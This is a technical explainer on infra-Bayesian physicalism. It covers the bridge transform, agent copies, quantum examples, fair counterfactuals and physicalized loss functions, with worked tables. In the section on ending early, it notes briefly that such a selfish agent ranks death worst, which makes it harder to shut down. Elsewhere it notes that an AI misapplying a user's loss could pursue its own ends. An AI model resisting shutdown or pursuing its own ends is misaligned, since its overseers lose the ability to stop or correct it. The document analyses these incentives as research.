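Under ⊤, nothing physical depends on which universe is correct, so under the conservative transform no program that distinguishes the universes counts as running. Ξ excludes universe 2, so α cannot contain it, and any program that distinguishes the universes counts as running. An agent that moved from ⊤ to Ξ would therefore go from certainty that the program isn't running to certainty that it is. With the original transform, the possibilities under ⊤ already included the pair (1, {1}), in which the program runs.

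Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the maximal members in 2021. They called it a "cheap" escape from monotonicity and expected the loss of refinement to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has proved a learning theorem for either version, so it is unclear how serious the damage is. Kosoy thinks the old asymmetry still applies to learning. An agent can learn that a program is running by finding something that depends on it, but it can never be confident that it has examined everything that might. That seems right, and the current in the base of the lamp illustrates it. Under the conservative transform, a hypothesis can include the claim that a program is absent, but the agent still has limited means of testing that claim.

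An advantage of the revision is its simpler account of what a hypothesis is. It takes beliefs about pairs (y, α) as basic, subject to the rule that ties knowledge of 7 × 9 to something in the universe computing it. The conservative transform can produce every hypothesis of this kind. Applying it to one of them, with α as the physical state, returns the same hypothesis. Mixtures and intersections of these hypotheses are also valid hypotheses.

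### How the agent finds itself

To locate itself in a hypothesis, the agent applies the transform and looks for the histories on which G is realized. In one example, the agent raises a hand, sees a red or green room, and raises a hand again. If G raises its left hand first, and the universe runs G on the empty history and on "left hand, red room", there is one copy of the agent, which sees a red room. If the universe also runs G on "left hand, green room", there are two copies with a common past. If the universe runs G on no history, the hypothesis contains no copy.

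Copies of the agent are distinct only if their histories differ. Two machines that run G on the same history realize the same computation, and α does not include the number of machines.

A copy's existence can also imply that the agent's code was run on an earlier history. Suppose that, according to a hypothesis, the universe runs G on "left hand, red room" exactly when G's first action is to raise its left hand. A proposition in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* then implies that G on the empty history is realized too. Whether the later copy exists depends on that first action, so the physical world must differ between the two possible actions. If the agent had four possible first actions instead of two, the universe would only have to depend on whether the action was "left", and might be the same for the other three.

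The physicalist agent does not update on its own existence. Hypotheses that predict its existence still matter more, because its choice of policy has more effect on the loss there. Suppose the agent compares two policies under three hypotheses, with invented numbers:

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Loss of policy 1 | Loss of policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe never runs G | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| There is one copy of the agent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
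| The universe runs G on every history | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The difference of 0.05 comes entirely from the hypothesis with one copy, even though its weight is only 0.1. The agent's policy makes no difference if the universe never runs G, or if it runs G on every history, in which case everything happens whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel note that a hypothesis with very many copies could still dominate if the loss depended only on the agent's actions and not on its observations, but they consider such losses contrived.

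The same reasoning applies to theories of the agent's origin. Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior weight, and the universe runs G with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.001 under the second. If the better policy lowers the loss by 0.5 wherever G runs, it lowers the expected loss by 0.45 under the first hypothesis and by 0.0005 under the second, so the hypothesis that explains the agent's existence has 900 times as much influence on its choice.

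This argument assumes that a hypothesis has a good reason for relating G's output to the physical world. A hypothesis could simply stipulate the connection, as the lamp examples do. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests measuring how strongly a hypothesis contains the agent by how much its predictions differ between policies. It also suggests judging how contrived the connection is by the complexity of G's source code relative to the physical hypothesis, which is the additional information needed to specify G once the physics is given. The less information needed, the more contrived the connection. These proposals are informal, and a theory of origin still lacks a definition.

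### Copies of an agent in a quantum world

The most detailed application of the transform so far is to an agent that observes a quantum system. The toy agent in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* consists of a policy and a memory tape, and it repeatedly measures its environment, records the result and acts. Γ contains only the agent's possible policies, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about which one it follows. For each policy, the *Born rule*, which converts a quantum state into probabilities for measurement results, gives the distribution of results for every possible measurement on the agent and environment together. The hypothesis leaves the correlations between the results of different measurements unspecified.

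In the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, each observation collapses the quantum state and leaves one result. The toy model has no collapse. Contrary to the natural conjecture, the bridge transform does not find a single copy of the agent with the usual probabilities for what it sees.

The counterexample uses a single qubit, a system with two basis states, which the agent finds in state 0 or state 1 with probability ½ each. It then presses or waits, so there are four policies. Someone outside could measure the agent and qubit together, in a way that has three possible results:

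| Action on seeing 0, action on seeing 1 | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, press | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Press, wait | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Wait, press | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Wait, wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent always presses, so that result A is certain. If the copy that sees 0 or the copy that sees 1 is missing, α must contain at least one other policy. By the test from the lamp example, sets containing "press, wait" can have a mass of at most ¼ in total, because that policy gives result A with probability only ¼. The same limit holds for "wait, press", and sets containing "wait, wait" can have no mass. The probability that either copy is missing is therefore at most ½, so both exist with probability at least ½.

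The physicalist account is a many-worlds interpretation, but it assigns probabilities to sets of worlds. These are related to the usual Born probabilities but not equal to them. If an event has Born probability p, the highest probability that no copy of the agent observes it lies between 1 − √(1 − (1 − p)²) and 1 − p. These bounds are about 0.86 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and about 0.00005 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Some copy therefore almost certainly sees a very likely result, but there may well be no copy that sees a very unlikely one. In the qubit example, the probability that no copy sees 0 is at most about 0.13, compared with ½ in the Copenhagen interpretation.

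The agent can also be more certain that a copy of it exists with a given short history than that any copy exists with a longer history that continues it. So, in a loose sense, branches of the quantum world can disappear. The conjectures about single copies may hold in the limit where the agent has very many possible actions, but this is unproved.

The Wigner's friend thought experiment shows that these differences can affect decisions. A friend in a laboratory measures a particle and acts on the result, and then Wigner measures the whole laboratory. The friend wants to avoid a particular result of Wigner's measurement. Her best policy if her measurement collapses the state is different from her best policy if the laboratory evolves without collapse, and the physicalist agent chooses the no-collapse policy. However, the best achievable average losses under the two interpretations converge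 in long interactions where the agent can always get from any observed state to any other.

The toy model sharply separates the agent from the environment, and the policy's effect on the physics is stipulated. The model therefore doesn't test whether an agent could find itself in an impartial description of a quantum universe. Several of the proofs use the monotonicity principle, so they don't automatically carry over to the conservative transform.

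### Whether being realized is an objective fact

The transform takes an agent's hypothesis as input, so Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is any objective fact about which programs a universe runs. At first the answer seems to be no, because a program counts as running whenever the agent is certain of its output, so which programs run would depend on what each agent knows. For example, an agent that is certain of the millionth digit of π will conclude that the universe computes this digit, while an agent that doesn't know the digit may not.

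The reply is that the agent is itself part of the universe. Once it has learned the digit, its memory is in a physical state that depends on the digit, so the universe contains a trace of the computation. A second agent that knows the first to be a rational physicalist must agree that if the first agent learns Θ, the facts implied by Θ are manifest. The seemingly subjective fact is therefore a physical fact about the first agent, which others can recognize.

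Kosoy and Appel conclude only that being realized is "possibly" objective in this sense, and they propose looking for theorems that would guarantee agreement between physicalist agents. They think such agreement matters for aligning an AI with its user. If the two disagree about which programs the universe runs, they can apply the same loss function and still minimize different things.

The reply works better for differences in mathematical knowledge than for differences in physical detail. Suppose one agent describes only the bulb of the timer lamp, and another also describes the current in its base. With the original transform, their beliefs are compatible, because the first agent allows that the universe may be running G. With the conservative transform, the first agent is certain that the universe doesn't run G and the second is certain that it does, although neither is mistaken about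 the bulb. An agreement theorem for the revised theory would therefore need a condition on how much physical detail the agents' hypotheses include.

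## What would happen if the code acted differently

The agent chooses between policies by working out, for each candidate π, how bad things could be if its code G computed π.

### Supposing that G follows a policy

To suppose that G behaves like π, the agent needs the set C^π of pairs (y, α) compatible with that behavior, where y is a computational universe and α represents its manifest facts. As in the coin example, it keeps only the contributions that put all their mass on C^π and takes the largest expected loss among them. Kosoy described this to Filan as a logical conjunction, in which the agent combines its beliefs with the statement that G acts in a certain way, just as it could combine them with the statement that some other program outputs 0. She added that physicalism requires some care in defining the statement about G.

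Kosoy and Appel write the loss of a policy as

L_pol(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤_C)(L), where C = C^π.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ζ is the prior, which gives each hypothesis Θᵢ a weight ζ(i). The weights add up to 1.
- Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) is the agent's overall belief about pairs (y, α), the weighted average of the bridge transforms of the Θᵢ without their physical states.
- ⊤_C is the set of all contributions with mass only on pairs in C, so the intersection with ⊤_C removes every contribution that conflicts with π.
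- L is the loss function, which assigns a number to each pair (y, α). As before, applying a set of contributions to L gives the largest expected loss.

Because contributions are never negative, a weighted average of them avoids the excluded pairs only if each one with positive weight does. The agent can therefore find the worst case separately for each hypothesis and then average:

L_pol(π, ζ) = Σᵢ ζ(i) × (the largest expected loss under Θᵢ that is compatible with π).

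Suppose the agent gives weight 0.4 to the lamp on a timer and 0.6 to the lamp with unreliable wiring from the earlier examples. Its loss is 1 if the universe doesn't run G. If it does, the loss is 0 when G outputs "press" and 0.5 when G outputs "wait". With the timer, the universe may not run G at all, so the worst expected loss is 1 for either output. With the unreliable wiring, the probability that the universe doesn't run G is at most 0.5, so the worst expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for pressing and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for waiting. Averaging over the hypotheses gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 for pressing and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85 for waiting, so the agent presses.

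The agent must apply the bridge transform before it supposes anything about G, because a program whose output is certain always counts as running. If the agent makes the supposition first, α loses every computational universe that conflicts with it (Kosoy and Appel, Proposition 2.14). An agent that fixed G's output on every history before applying the transform would therefore conclude that G runs on every history, in any universe.

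### The naive definition

The simplest choice for C^π requires G to agree with π everywhere. By Definition 1.4, a pair (y, α) belongs to C^π_naive if and only if G^y(h) = π(h) for every history h in H. Kosoy and Appel associate this counterfactual with updateless decision theory. Membership in C^π_naive depends only on y, so it doesn't matter which runs of G are realized.

Kosoy and Appel object that the naive definition makes the agent answerable for copies of itself with false memories. Anyone with a computer can run G on a history that never happened, which produces a copy that "remembers" actions the agent never took. Under the naive definition, π also determines what this copy does. They consider this unfair and argue that it makes any guarantee about learning impossible, because an agent can learn only if it can trust its own memory and the computer on which it runs other programs.

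### The fair definition

Kosoy and Appel's alternative, Definition 1.5, imposes π only on histories that count as real memories. Write H(y, α) for the set of these histories. A history h belongs to H(y, α) if it meets two conditions:

1. For every earlier point in h, where the history so far was g and the recorded next action was a, G^y′(g) = a for every y′ in α.
2. Some full destiny d that continues h is consistent with y, in the sense that the agent's computer reports the outputs that programs have in y.

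A pair (y, α) belongs to C^π_fair if and only if G^y(h) = π(h) for every h in H(y, α).

The first condition requires that the actions recorded in h are actions that G outputs, and that the physical world reflects this. If h is "left hand, red room", G must raise its left hand on the empty history in every member of α. The empty history contains no actions, so it always meets this condition.

The second condition uses a relation between destinies and computational universes that Kosoy and Appel leave mostly unspecified, so that the theory doesn't depend on how the computer works. Suppose one of the agent's actions is a command to run the primality test P. If P outputs 1 in y, the history "ran P, saw 1" can meet the condition, but "ran P, saw 0" cannot. A copy that remembers seeing 0 has been misled about its computer, and the agent isn't responsible for it.

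Any pair that agrees with π everywhere also agrees with it on the real memories, so C^π_naive is contained in C^π_fair. The fair definition takes the worst case over this larger set, so a policy's fair loss is never lower than its naive loss. It is higher when something bad could happen through a copy that the policy no longer controls.

### A copy with a false memory

A small example shows the difference between the two definitions. There are two actions, a and b, and one observation, o. The agent acts, sees o and acts again, so there are three histories: "start", "a then o" and "b then o". The physical world contains a record of G's first action and a simulator that always runs G on "b then o". The loss is 10 if G outputs b in the simulation and 0 if it outputs a. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about G, and its computer plays no part.

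| First action under π | π's answer on "b then o" | Naive loss | Fair loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0 | 10 |
| a | b | 10 | 10 |
| b | a | 0 | 0 |
| b | b | 10 | 10 |

Suppose π starts with a. The physical record of the first action ensures that G's first action is a in every member of α. The history "b then o" contains an action that G didn't take, so it fails the first condition. The fair definition therefore leaves G's answer to that history open, and the worst possible answer is b, which gives a loss of 10. If π starts with b, the simulated memory is correct about the agent's past. Then both definitions impose π's answer, and the loss depends on that answer.

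The fair definition has an odd consequence in this example if we add 3 to the loss whenever G starts with b. Under the naive definition, the best policy starts with a and answers a in the simulation, for a loss of 0. Under the fair definition, starting with a gives a loss of 10, while starting with b and answering a gives a loss of only 3. The agent therefore accepts a loss of 3 to make the simulated copy's memory true, because its policy covers that copy only if the memory is true. It would have done better to start with a, as long as its code also answered a in the simulation.

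The fair definition has an advantage when the agent has something to learn. An agent's *regret* is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for the true hypothesis. Suppose that starting with b now incurs a loss of 20, and that two hypotheses about the simulator are equally likely. Under one, the loss is 10 if the copy answers b, as before, and under the other, it is 10 if the copy answers a. The simulated copy has the same memory in both cases, so it cannot tell which answer is right, even if the real agent sees something that shows which hypothesis is true.

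With naive counterfactuals, an agent that knew the true hypothesis could choose the right answer for the copy and reach a loss of 0. An agent that doesn't know has to fix one answer for both hypotheses, so its average loss, and therefore its average regret, is at least 5. No observation by the real agent can reduce this regret. With fair counterfactuals, the best policy starts with a and has a loss of 10 under either hypothesis, whether or not the agent knows which is true, so its regret is zero. The simulator can still harm the agent, but the fair definition treats that damage as fixed, so it doesn't add to the agent's regret.

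An accurate memory is not enough to meet the first condition. Suppose the universe contains the simulator but never runs G on the empty history. Even if π starts with b, nothing physical reflects G's first action, so α can include computational universes in which that action is a. The memory "b then o" therefore doesn't count as real, even though G would have done b, and the fair loss is 10 for every policy. An agent that someone switches on with an invented past is in the same position, even if the inventor guesses its behaviour correctly.

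### The informal and formal versions

Before giving the formal definition, Kosoy and Appel say informally that a history h is real if and only if the universe runs G on every prefix of h, meaning every history that h continues. The formal definition differs in two small ways, both improvements.

Unlike the informal statement, the formal definition also requires the actions recorded in a history to match G's output. In the table's first row, the universe runs G on the empty history, because it contains a record of the first action, and on "b then o", in the simulator. Taken literally, the informal statement would therefore count "b then o" as real, although G's first action was a. The formal definition excludes this false memory only because G did not produce the recorded action b.

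The other difference is that the formal definition checks only the earlier points in h, whereas "every prefix" would normally include h itself, so the definition doesn't require the universe to run G on h. This usually makes no difference to the loss, because if nothing physical depends on what G does on h, the agent can suppose any answer there without changing anything else.

Imposing π on the empty history can matter when the universe reflects only part of G's answer. One example is the robot with the circuit that checks whether the two bits of its move differ. If the robot acts once, G's answer on the empty history is only partly realized. Let the loss be 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. If the fair definition ignored the empty history for that reason, every policy would be compatible with every result of the circuit, so each would have a worst-case loss of 1. But the formal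 definition imposes π on the empty history, which gives the correct losses of 0 for north, encoded as 00, and 1 for south, encoded as 10.

### False observations

The first condition tests the actions in a history but not the observations. The second tests only observations that come from the agent's computer. A copy can therefore have a false memory of what it saw through a camera, and the agent will still be answerable for it as long as the copy remembers the right actions.

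Suppose a coin is under one of two cups, with probability ½ for each. The agent lifts one cup and sees either the coin or nothing. It then takes one of the cups, with a loss of 1 if that cup is empty. A simulator also runs a copy of G on a false memory of having lifted the left cup. If the coin is under the left cup, the copy remembers finding that cup empty. If the coin is under the right cup, the copy remembers seeing it under the left. The simulator adds 3 to the loss if the copy takes the cup that holds the coin according to its memory.

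Any policy that starts by lifting the left cup makes the action in the copy's memory true. Both "left, coin" and "left, empty" then meet the first condition. The computer plays no part, so they also meet the second. The fair definition imposes π on both histories, with these losses:

| What the agent does after lifting the left cup | Coin on the left | Coin on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
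| Takes the cup where it believes the coin is | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Takes the other cup | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Always takes the left cup | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 |
| Always takes the right cup | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 |

In each sum, the first number is the loss from the real choice and the second is the simulator's penalty. If the agent lifts the right cup first, the copy's memory contains an action the agent didn't take, and the worst-case penalty is 3 under any policy. The best policy overall is to lift the left cup, see exactly where the coin is and take the empty cup.

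An agent that knew from the beginning where the coin was could always take that cup, for a loss of 0. The best policy for an agent that has to find out therefore has a regret of 1, even though looking adds no loss and always shows where the coin is. If the simulator ran its copy through many rounds and the copy remembered its own answers, the same conflict could arise in each round.

The second condition prevents this problem when the information comes from the computer. Suppose the agent first runs P instead of lifting a cup, and the coin is on the left exactly when P outputs 1. The simulator now gives its copy a false memory of P's output. That memory fails the second condition, so the worst-case penalty is 3 for every policy. Following P's true output gives a loss of 3, and doing the opposite gives a loss of 4. Always taking the same cup gives a loss of 3 or 4, depending on where the coin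 is. The agent should therefore trust its computer and take the cup with the coin.

Extending the second condition to all observations is difficult because a pair (y, α) contains nothing that distinguishes a robot's run of G from a simulator's. If the simulator runs G on "left, empty", the universe contains a copy of the agent that sees an empty cup, and from a physicalist point of view that copy is as real as the one in the robot. Calling its observation false assumes that one of the copies is the original. A stricter definition could also change how the agent behaves towards predictors that simulate it on observations it never makes. An updateless agent may want its policy to cover those simulations.

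### The evidence for the fair definition

Kosoy and Appel call Definition 1.5 tentative. Their one result in its favour is that C^π_fair depends only on what π does on possible inputs. So two policies have the same fair loss if they differ only on histories containing an action they would not have taken, as the first two rows of the simulator table illustrate.

Suppose a pair (y, α) is compatible with π, and let h be a real memory. Every earlier history within h is also a real memory, so G^y agrees with π on each of them. By the first condition, G^y produces the actions recorded in h, so π would have produced them too. Therefore h can arise from following π. This argument does not depend on what π does on any other history.

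The fair definition greatly reduces the number of policies the agent has to compare. The robot with four moves, two colours of room and two steps has 262,144 policies, all of which count as different under the naive definition. Under the fair definition, only the first move and the responses to the two colours after that move matter, which leaves at most 4 × 4² = 64 cases.

The result is a reasonable check but weak evidence that this is the right definition. A definition that imposed π only on the empty history would also depend only on possible inputs, but would be useless for choosing any later action. The result also doesn't address the original argument for fairness, which was about learning.

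Kosoy and Appel say the test still missing is a *regret bound*, a proof that an agent's regret stays below some limit, preferably one that becomes negligible as the agent gains experience. They suggest, for example, that an agent should be able to achieve low regret if an experiment can reveal the true hypothesis with little loss. Proving such a bound for agents that use fair counterfactuals would support the definition.

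The example with the cups shows that the theorem would need a further assumption. Lifting a cup causes no loss and reveals the true hypothesis, but the regret is still 1. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists an uncorrupted memory among the assumptions that formal guarantees require. But in this example, the agent that actually lifts the cup has a correct memory, and another copy causes the problem. The assumption would have to cover every copy whose remembered actions are real, or at least limit how much loss the copies with false observations can cause.

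The 2025 revision does not fill this gap, and refers readers to the 2021 work for a fuller description of physicalist agents. It calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the theory, and says researchers still have to define a suitable notion of regret for physicalist agents before they can prove bounds on it.

Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning that treats the problem differently, by having the agent do all its learning on a trusted computer before it deals with the outside world. She argues that an agent cannot in general learn about the physical universe, because it cannot undo some mistakes, called traps. It can learn about mathematics by running computations, if it has enough computing power and can ignore their side effects.

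The counterfactual in this proposal imposes a policy only on copies of the learning program connected to a working computer, which preserves the idea behind the second condition. But it covers every sequence of outside actions and observations, without testing whether the remembered actions are real. False memories of the outside world can't interfere with learning, because the learning is over before the agent has any such memories. Kosoy's sketch gives the regret bound that a learning agent should satisfy, but doesn't prove that any agent satisfies it.

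## Loss functions that refer to the agent's own histories

To compare policies, the agent needs a loss for every pair (y, α) of a computational universe and its manifest facts. The earlier examples used stipulated losses, such as 10 when a simulated copy outputs b. Kosoy and Appel also give general recipes for turning familiar preferences, about the agent's own life or the world around it, into losses on these pairs.

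### Why the loss depends on computations

A Cartesian agent's loss is a function of its actions and observations, so it has no direct way to care about anything it doesn't observe. Kosoy raised this problem with Filan. A person can care about someone's suffering without seeing it, and an agent can want paperclips to exist in places it never looks.

Defining the loss on physical states instead would tie it to one hypothesis, because each hypothesis has its own set Φ of physical states. If one hypothesis describes the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields, a loss defined on the states of the first assigns no values to the states of the second. An agent faces this problem, known as an *ontological crisis*, when its best theory of the world turns out to use different concepts from the ones in which its values are defined.

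Each hypothesis could come with a map from its Φ to a fixed set of states in which paperclips are basic objects. Kosoy and Appel reject this because the map would be another bridge rule, with the same faults as those they had removed. The clause "if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles" is short in a language that mentions paperclips, just as "all the pixels are black" is short in the language of a camera.

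In infra-Bayesian physicalism, value belongs to the computations that physical processes realize. The bridge transform turns every hypothesis into beliefs about the same pairs (y, α), so a loss function on these pairs applies to every hypothesis. The set α determines which programs are realized and what they output, and y gives the outputs of the programs that are not realized.

A paperclip maximizer of this kind needs a model of physics in which it can define a paperclip. It then wants the universe to run computations from that model that contain many paperclips. Kosoy accepts that such an agent sees no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. When Filan asked her to compare a quantum universe that contains a simulation of a classical world with a classical universe that contains a simulation of a quantum one, she agreed that a physicalist loss can't really distinguish between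 them. The agent also can't want chairs if the world is fundamentally classical and sofas if it is fundamentally quantum. Kosoy said that one might find this objectionable or liberating. The theory cannot represent the preference of someone who values real trees but not simulated ones.

### Losses that take the code as an argument

Histories are inputs to G, so the agent associates l(h), the loss of living through history h, with the computation G(h). In Kosoy's example, a selfish agent wants the universe to run its source code on an input that describes taking a nice bath and eating tasty food.

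A loss function that refers to the agent's own histories must identify which program is "me". Kosoy and Appel therefore allow a loss of the form L(⌜G⌝, y, α), where ⌜G⌝ gives the program ⌜G(h)⌝ for every history h. "My happiness" depends on ⌜G⌝, while "Alice's happiness" refers to one particular program, such as a detailed model of Alice's brain, and is the same whatever code the agent has.

Suppose two robots with source codes G and K share one charger. Each has the selfish loss "0 if the universe runs my code on the history 'asked, charged', and 1 otherwise". A loss that doesn't refer to the robot's own code could instead be 0 if the universe runs Alice's program on an input describing a hot bath, and 1 otherwise.

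| What the universe runs | Selfish loss of the robot with code G | Selfish loss of the robot with code K | Loss based on Alice, for either robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| G on "asked, charged" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| K on "asked, charged" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice's program on "hot bath" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two robots compete for the charger even though their selfish loss functions have the same formula. They have no conflict if both use the loss based on Alice.

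*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that defining when two physicalist agents have the same goals is trivial, because all their reward functions have the same domain. Cartesian agents with different actions or observations have reward functions with different domains. The claim about physicalist agents is right for losses like the one based on Alice. Agents that consider the same set of programs have the same pairs (y, α), and two such losses express the same goals if they are equal on every pair.

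For selfish losses, "the same goals" could mean the same formula or the same function once each agent has inserted its own code. The robots share the formula but not the function. The formula doesn't have a universal domain, because ⌜G⌝ assigns programs to histories, which consist of a particular agent's actions and observations. Two agents with different cameras and motors can't use one formula without some translation between their histories, which is the Cartesian difficulty again. Inserting the code gives functions with a common domain, but if having the same goals means having the same function, selfish agents with different code will rarely have the same goals.

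Kosoy and Appel suggest that a common domain could make it easier to transfer a loss function from a user to an AI with different actions and observations. The distinction matters if the user's loss is selfish, because the AI then needs the version with the user's code already inserted. An AI that received the formula and inserted its own code would pursue its own happiness instead of the user's.

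### The physicalized loss

An ordinary selfish loss L assigns a number to each complete life, called a destiny. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 3.1 extends L to cases where the universe runs G for only part of a life, or for several lives at once.

It starts from the real memories H(y, α) used in the fair counterfactual. If h is a real memory and a is an action, then ha is an *experienced history* when G^y′(h) = a for every y′ in α. This means that every evaluation of G along the way, including the last one, is realized and gives the recorded action. With X(y, α) for the set of experienced histories, the *physicalized loss* is

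L_phys(y, α) = min over ha in X(y, α) of (max over destinies d that begin with ha of L(d)).

Each experienced history has a value, which is the loss of the worst complete life that begins with it. The overall loss is the lowest of these values.

Suppose the agent chooses a or b, sees o, and then chooses a or b again. The loss does not depend on the agent's computer, and its values are L(aoa) = 1, L(aob) = 4, L(boa) = 2 and L(bob) = 3.

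| Where the universe runs G, and the output | Experienced histories | Worst life beginning with each | L_phys |
|---|---|---|---|
| "start": a; "a then o": a | a, aoa | 4, 1 | 1 |
| "start": a; "a then o": b | a, aob | 4, 4 | 4 |
| "start": b; "b then o": a | b, boa | 3, 2 | 2 |
| "start": b; "b then o": b | b, bob | 3, 3 | 3 |
| "start": a | a | 4 | 4 |
| "start": b | b | 3 | 3 |
| "start": a; "b then o": a or b | a | 4 | 4 |

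In the first row, the history a could continue as aoa or aob, so its worst life has a loss of 4. But the universe also runs G on "a then o", where it outputs a. This completes the life aoa, so the minimum is 1. Extending a history leaves fewer possible continuations, so the worst life of the longer history is never worse than that of the shorter one. Therefore, only the longest experienced history of each copy affects the result.

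The first four rows reproduce the ordinary loss of the completed life, as happens whenever the experienced histories are exactly the beginnings of one destiny. In the last row, the universe runs G on "b then o" although G started with a. That history is a false memory, so the result is the same as if the universe had run G only at the start.

These calculations use only α. The computational universe y matters when the agent has a computer, because a history in which the computer reports a false output cannot be a real memory.

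If the universe doesn't run G at the start, there are no experienced histories, so the formula takes a minimum over an empty set. It is better to define this minimum as the loss of the worst destiny, which is 4 here, than as infinity, a common convention in mathematics. With infinity, every policy would have infinite loss whenever a hypothesis gave positive probability to the universe not running G, and the agent couldn't compare its policies. Using the worst destiny's loss treats the agent as having a life about which nothing is settled, so that every destiny is a possible continuation. A constant smaller than 4 wouldn't work, because non-existence would then be better than the life aob, and the 2021 theory cannot accommodate a loss that rises when the universe runs more of G.

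The same convention applies when the universe runs only part of G's first choice. In the earlier example, where a motor reads one bit of the robot's move, α was {south, west}. Its members differ in the action, so there is no experienced history. The physicalized loss gives no credit for a partly realized choice, even though the physical world depends on that choice.

### Lives in a simulation

The definition of an experienced history doesn't mention a body or a location. So a history that no robot lives through can affect the loss if a simulator runs G on it, the past actions in it are G's own, and the universe also runs G at each earlier point.

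Suppose the agent raises its left hand, and its robot then sees a red room and acts again. A life with a red room has a loss of 0.9, and a life with a green room has a loss of 0.1. If a simulator also runs G on "left hand, green room", both lives are experienced and the physicalized loss is 0.1. If the simulator runs G on "right hand, green room" instead, the loss remains 0.9, because G didn't raise its right hand.

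A selfish agent could use this to lower its loss if one of its actions starts a computer that runs G on the history "started the computer, warm bath". The remembered action is correct, so the simulated bath counts, even if the robot is standing in a cold room. The simulation would have to continue to the time horizon, since the worst continuation applies to any missing part of the life. From a computationalist point of view, the universe does contain a copy of the agent in a warm bath, so the agent isn't deceiving itself. Similarly, a predictor that runs G to find out what the agent would do can affect the agent's loss through histories that never occur outside the predictor.

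Like the fair counterfactual, the physicalized loss doesn't check observations from a camera. In the coin-and-cups example, this gap made the agent answerable for invented observations, but here it lets the agent benefit from them.

Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the continuity of an agent's life. Kosoy answered that the continuity is logical, not physical. If the actions and observations resume from where they stopped, there is no gap in the history. The first step could run on one machine and the next on another a century later.

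In contrast, a copy whose past was never run has no experienced history. Suppose someone creates a copy of the agent with a detailed but invented childhood and then gives it a pleasant life. If nothing physical depends on what G would have done in that childhood, the pleasant life doesn't lower the physicalized loss. This restriction makes sense for learning but is much less convincing as a judgement about whose experiences matter.

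### Ending early

In the table, a life that stops after the first action gets the loss of its worst continuation, which is 4 after a and 3 after b. The selfish agent can therefore never do better by stopping than by continuing from the same point. Kosoy and Appel describe death as the worst outcome for such an agent and note that this makes it harder to get the agent to shut down. But death is the worst outcome only among those that share the same history. Stopping after b gives a loss of 3, which is lower than the loss of the complete life aob.

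The possibility of an early end also affects what the agent does beforehand. Suppose there is a probability q that the universe will stop running G after its first action. The two best policies have these expected losses:

- a, then a: (1 − q) × 1 + q × 4 = 1 + 3q
- b, then a: (1 − q) × 2 + q × 3 = 2 + q

The agent should start with a if q is below ½ and with b if q is above ½. At q = 0.8, for instance, the loss is 3.4 if it starts with a and 2.8 if it starts with b.

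Neither policy leads to the life aob, but L(aob) determines the loss of stopping after a. If L(aob) were 40 instead of 4, the first policy's loss would be 1 + 39q, and the agent should start with b whenever q exceeds 1/38. So a terrible life that the agent would never choose can make it avoid a good action that carries a small risk of shutdown. This seems like a poor model of what people want when they plan for the possibility of dying.

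People can also imagine lives worse than death. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists, since our ancestors had no need to be. If so, a theory of human preferences might have to specify which of several copies "I" will experience being. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that people should accept its odd consequences.

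Another suggestion is that an agent can never be certain that its death is final, because it has never died before. Suppose that after starting with a, it gives probability 0.1 to an afterlife that completes the life aoa. The expected loss of dying is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, which is lower than the loss of 4 from continuing with b. The agent then chooses as if it considered some lives worse than death. But a person can hold that view without any hope of an afterlife, so the suggestion reproduces the preference without explaining it.

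### Several copies

When copies of the agent have different histories, the best-off copy determines the physicalized loss. Suppose one option leads to two copies with losses of 1 and 4, and another leads to two copies with losses of 2 each. The agent chooses the first option, although its average loss is higher (2.5 rather than 2). Creating another copy also never increases the agent's loss, however bad that copy's life will be. Before a lottery with a thousand possible results, the agent could arrange to run its code on every result, and its loss would then be that of the winning copy.

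Kosoy gave Filan an argument for counting copies with the same history only once. Two servers running an AI in different rooms seem to be two copies of it, but the count is less clear if the servers stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. Thicker wires also shouldn't make a computer contain more copies. She concluded that the number of identical copies isn't well defined.

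This is a good reason not to count identical copies, but it doesn't show that the best-off copy should determine the loss when copies see different things. That choice comes from the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more programs never increases the loss, though other choices also satisfy the principle. Kosoy illustrated the principle to a reader with an agent that has no memory and can only experience a red room or a green room. The loss must be highest when the universe runs neither experience and lowest when it runs both. The numbers below are invented.

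| Rule for several copies | Neither | Red only | Green only | Both | Satisfies monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Sum of the benefits | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Average of the copies | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | No |
| Worst-off copy | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |

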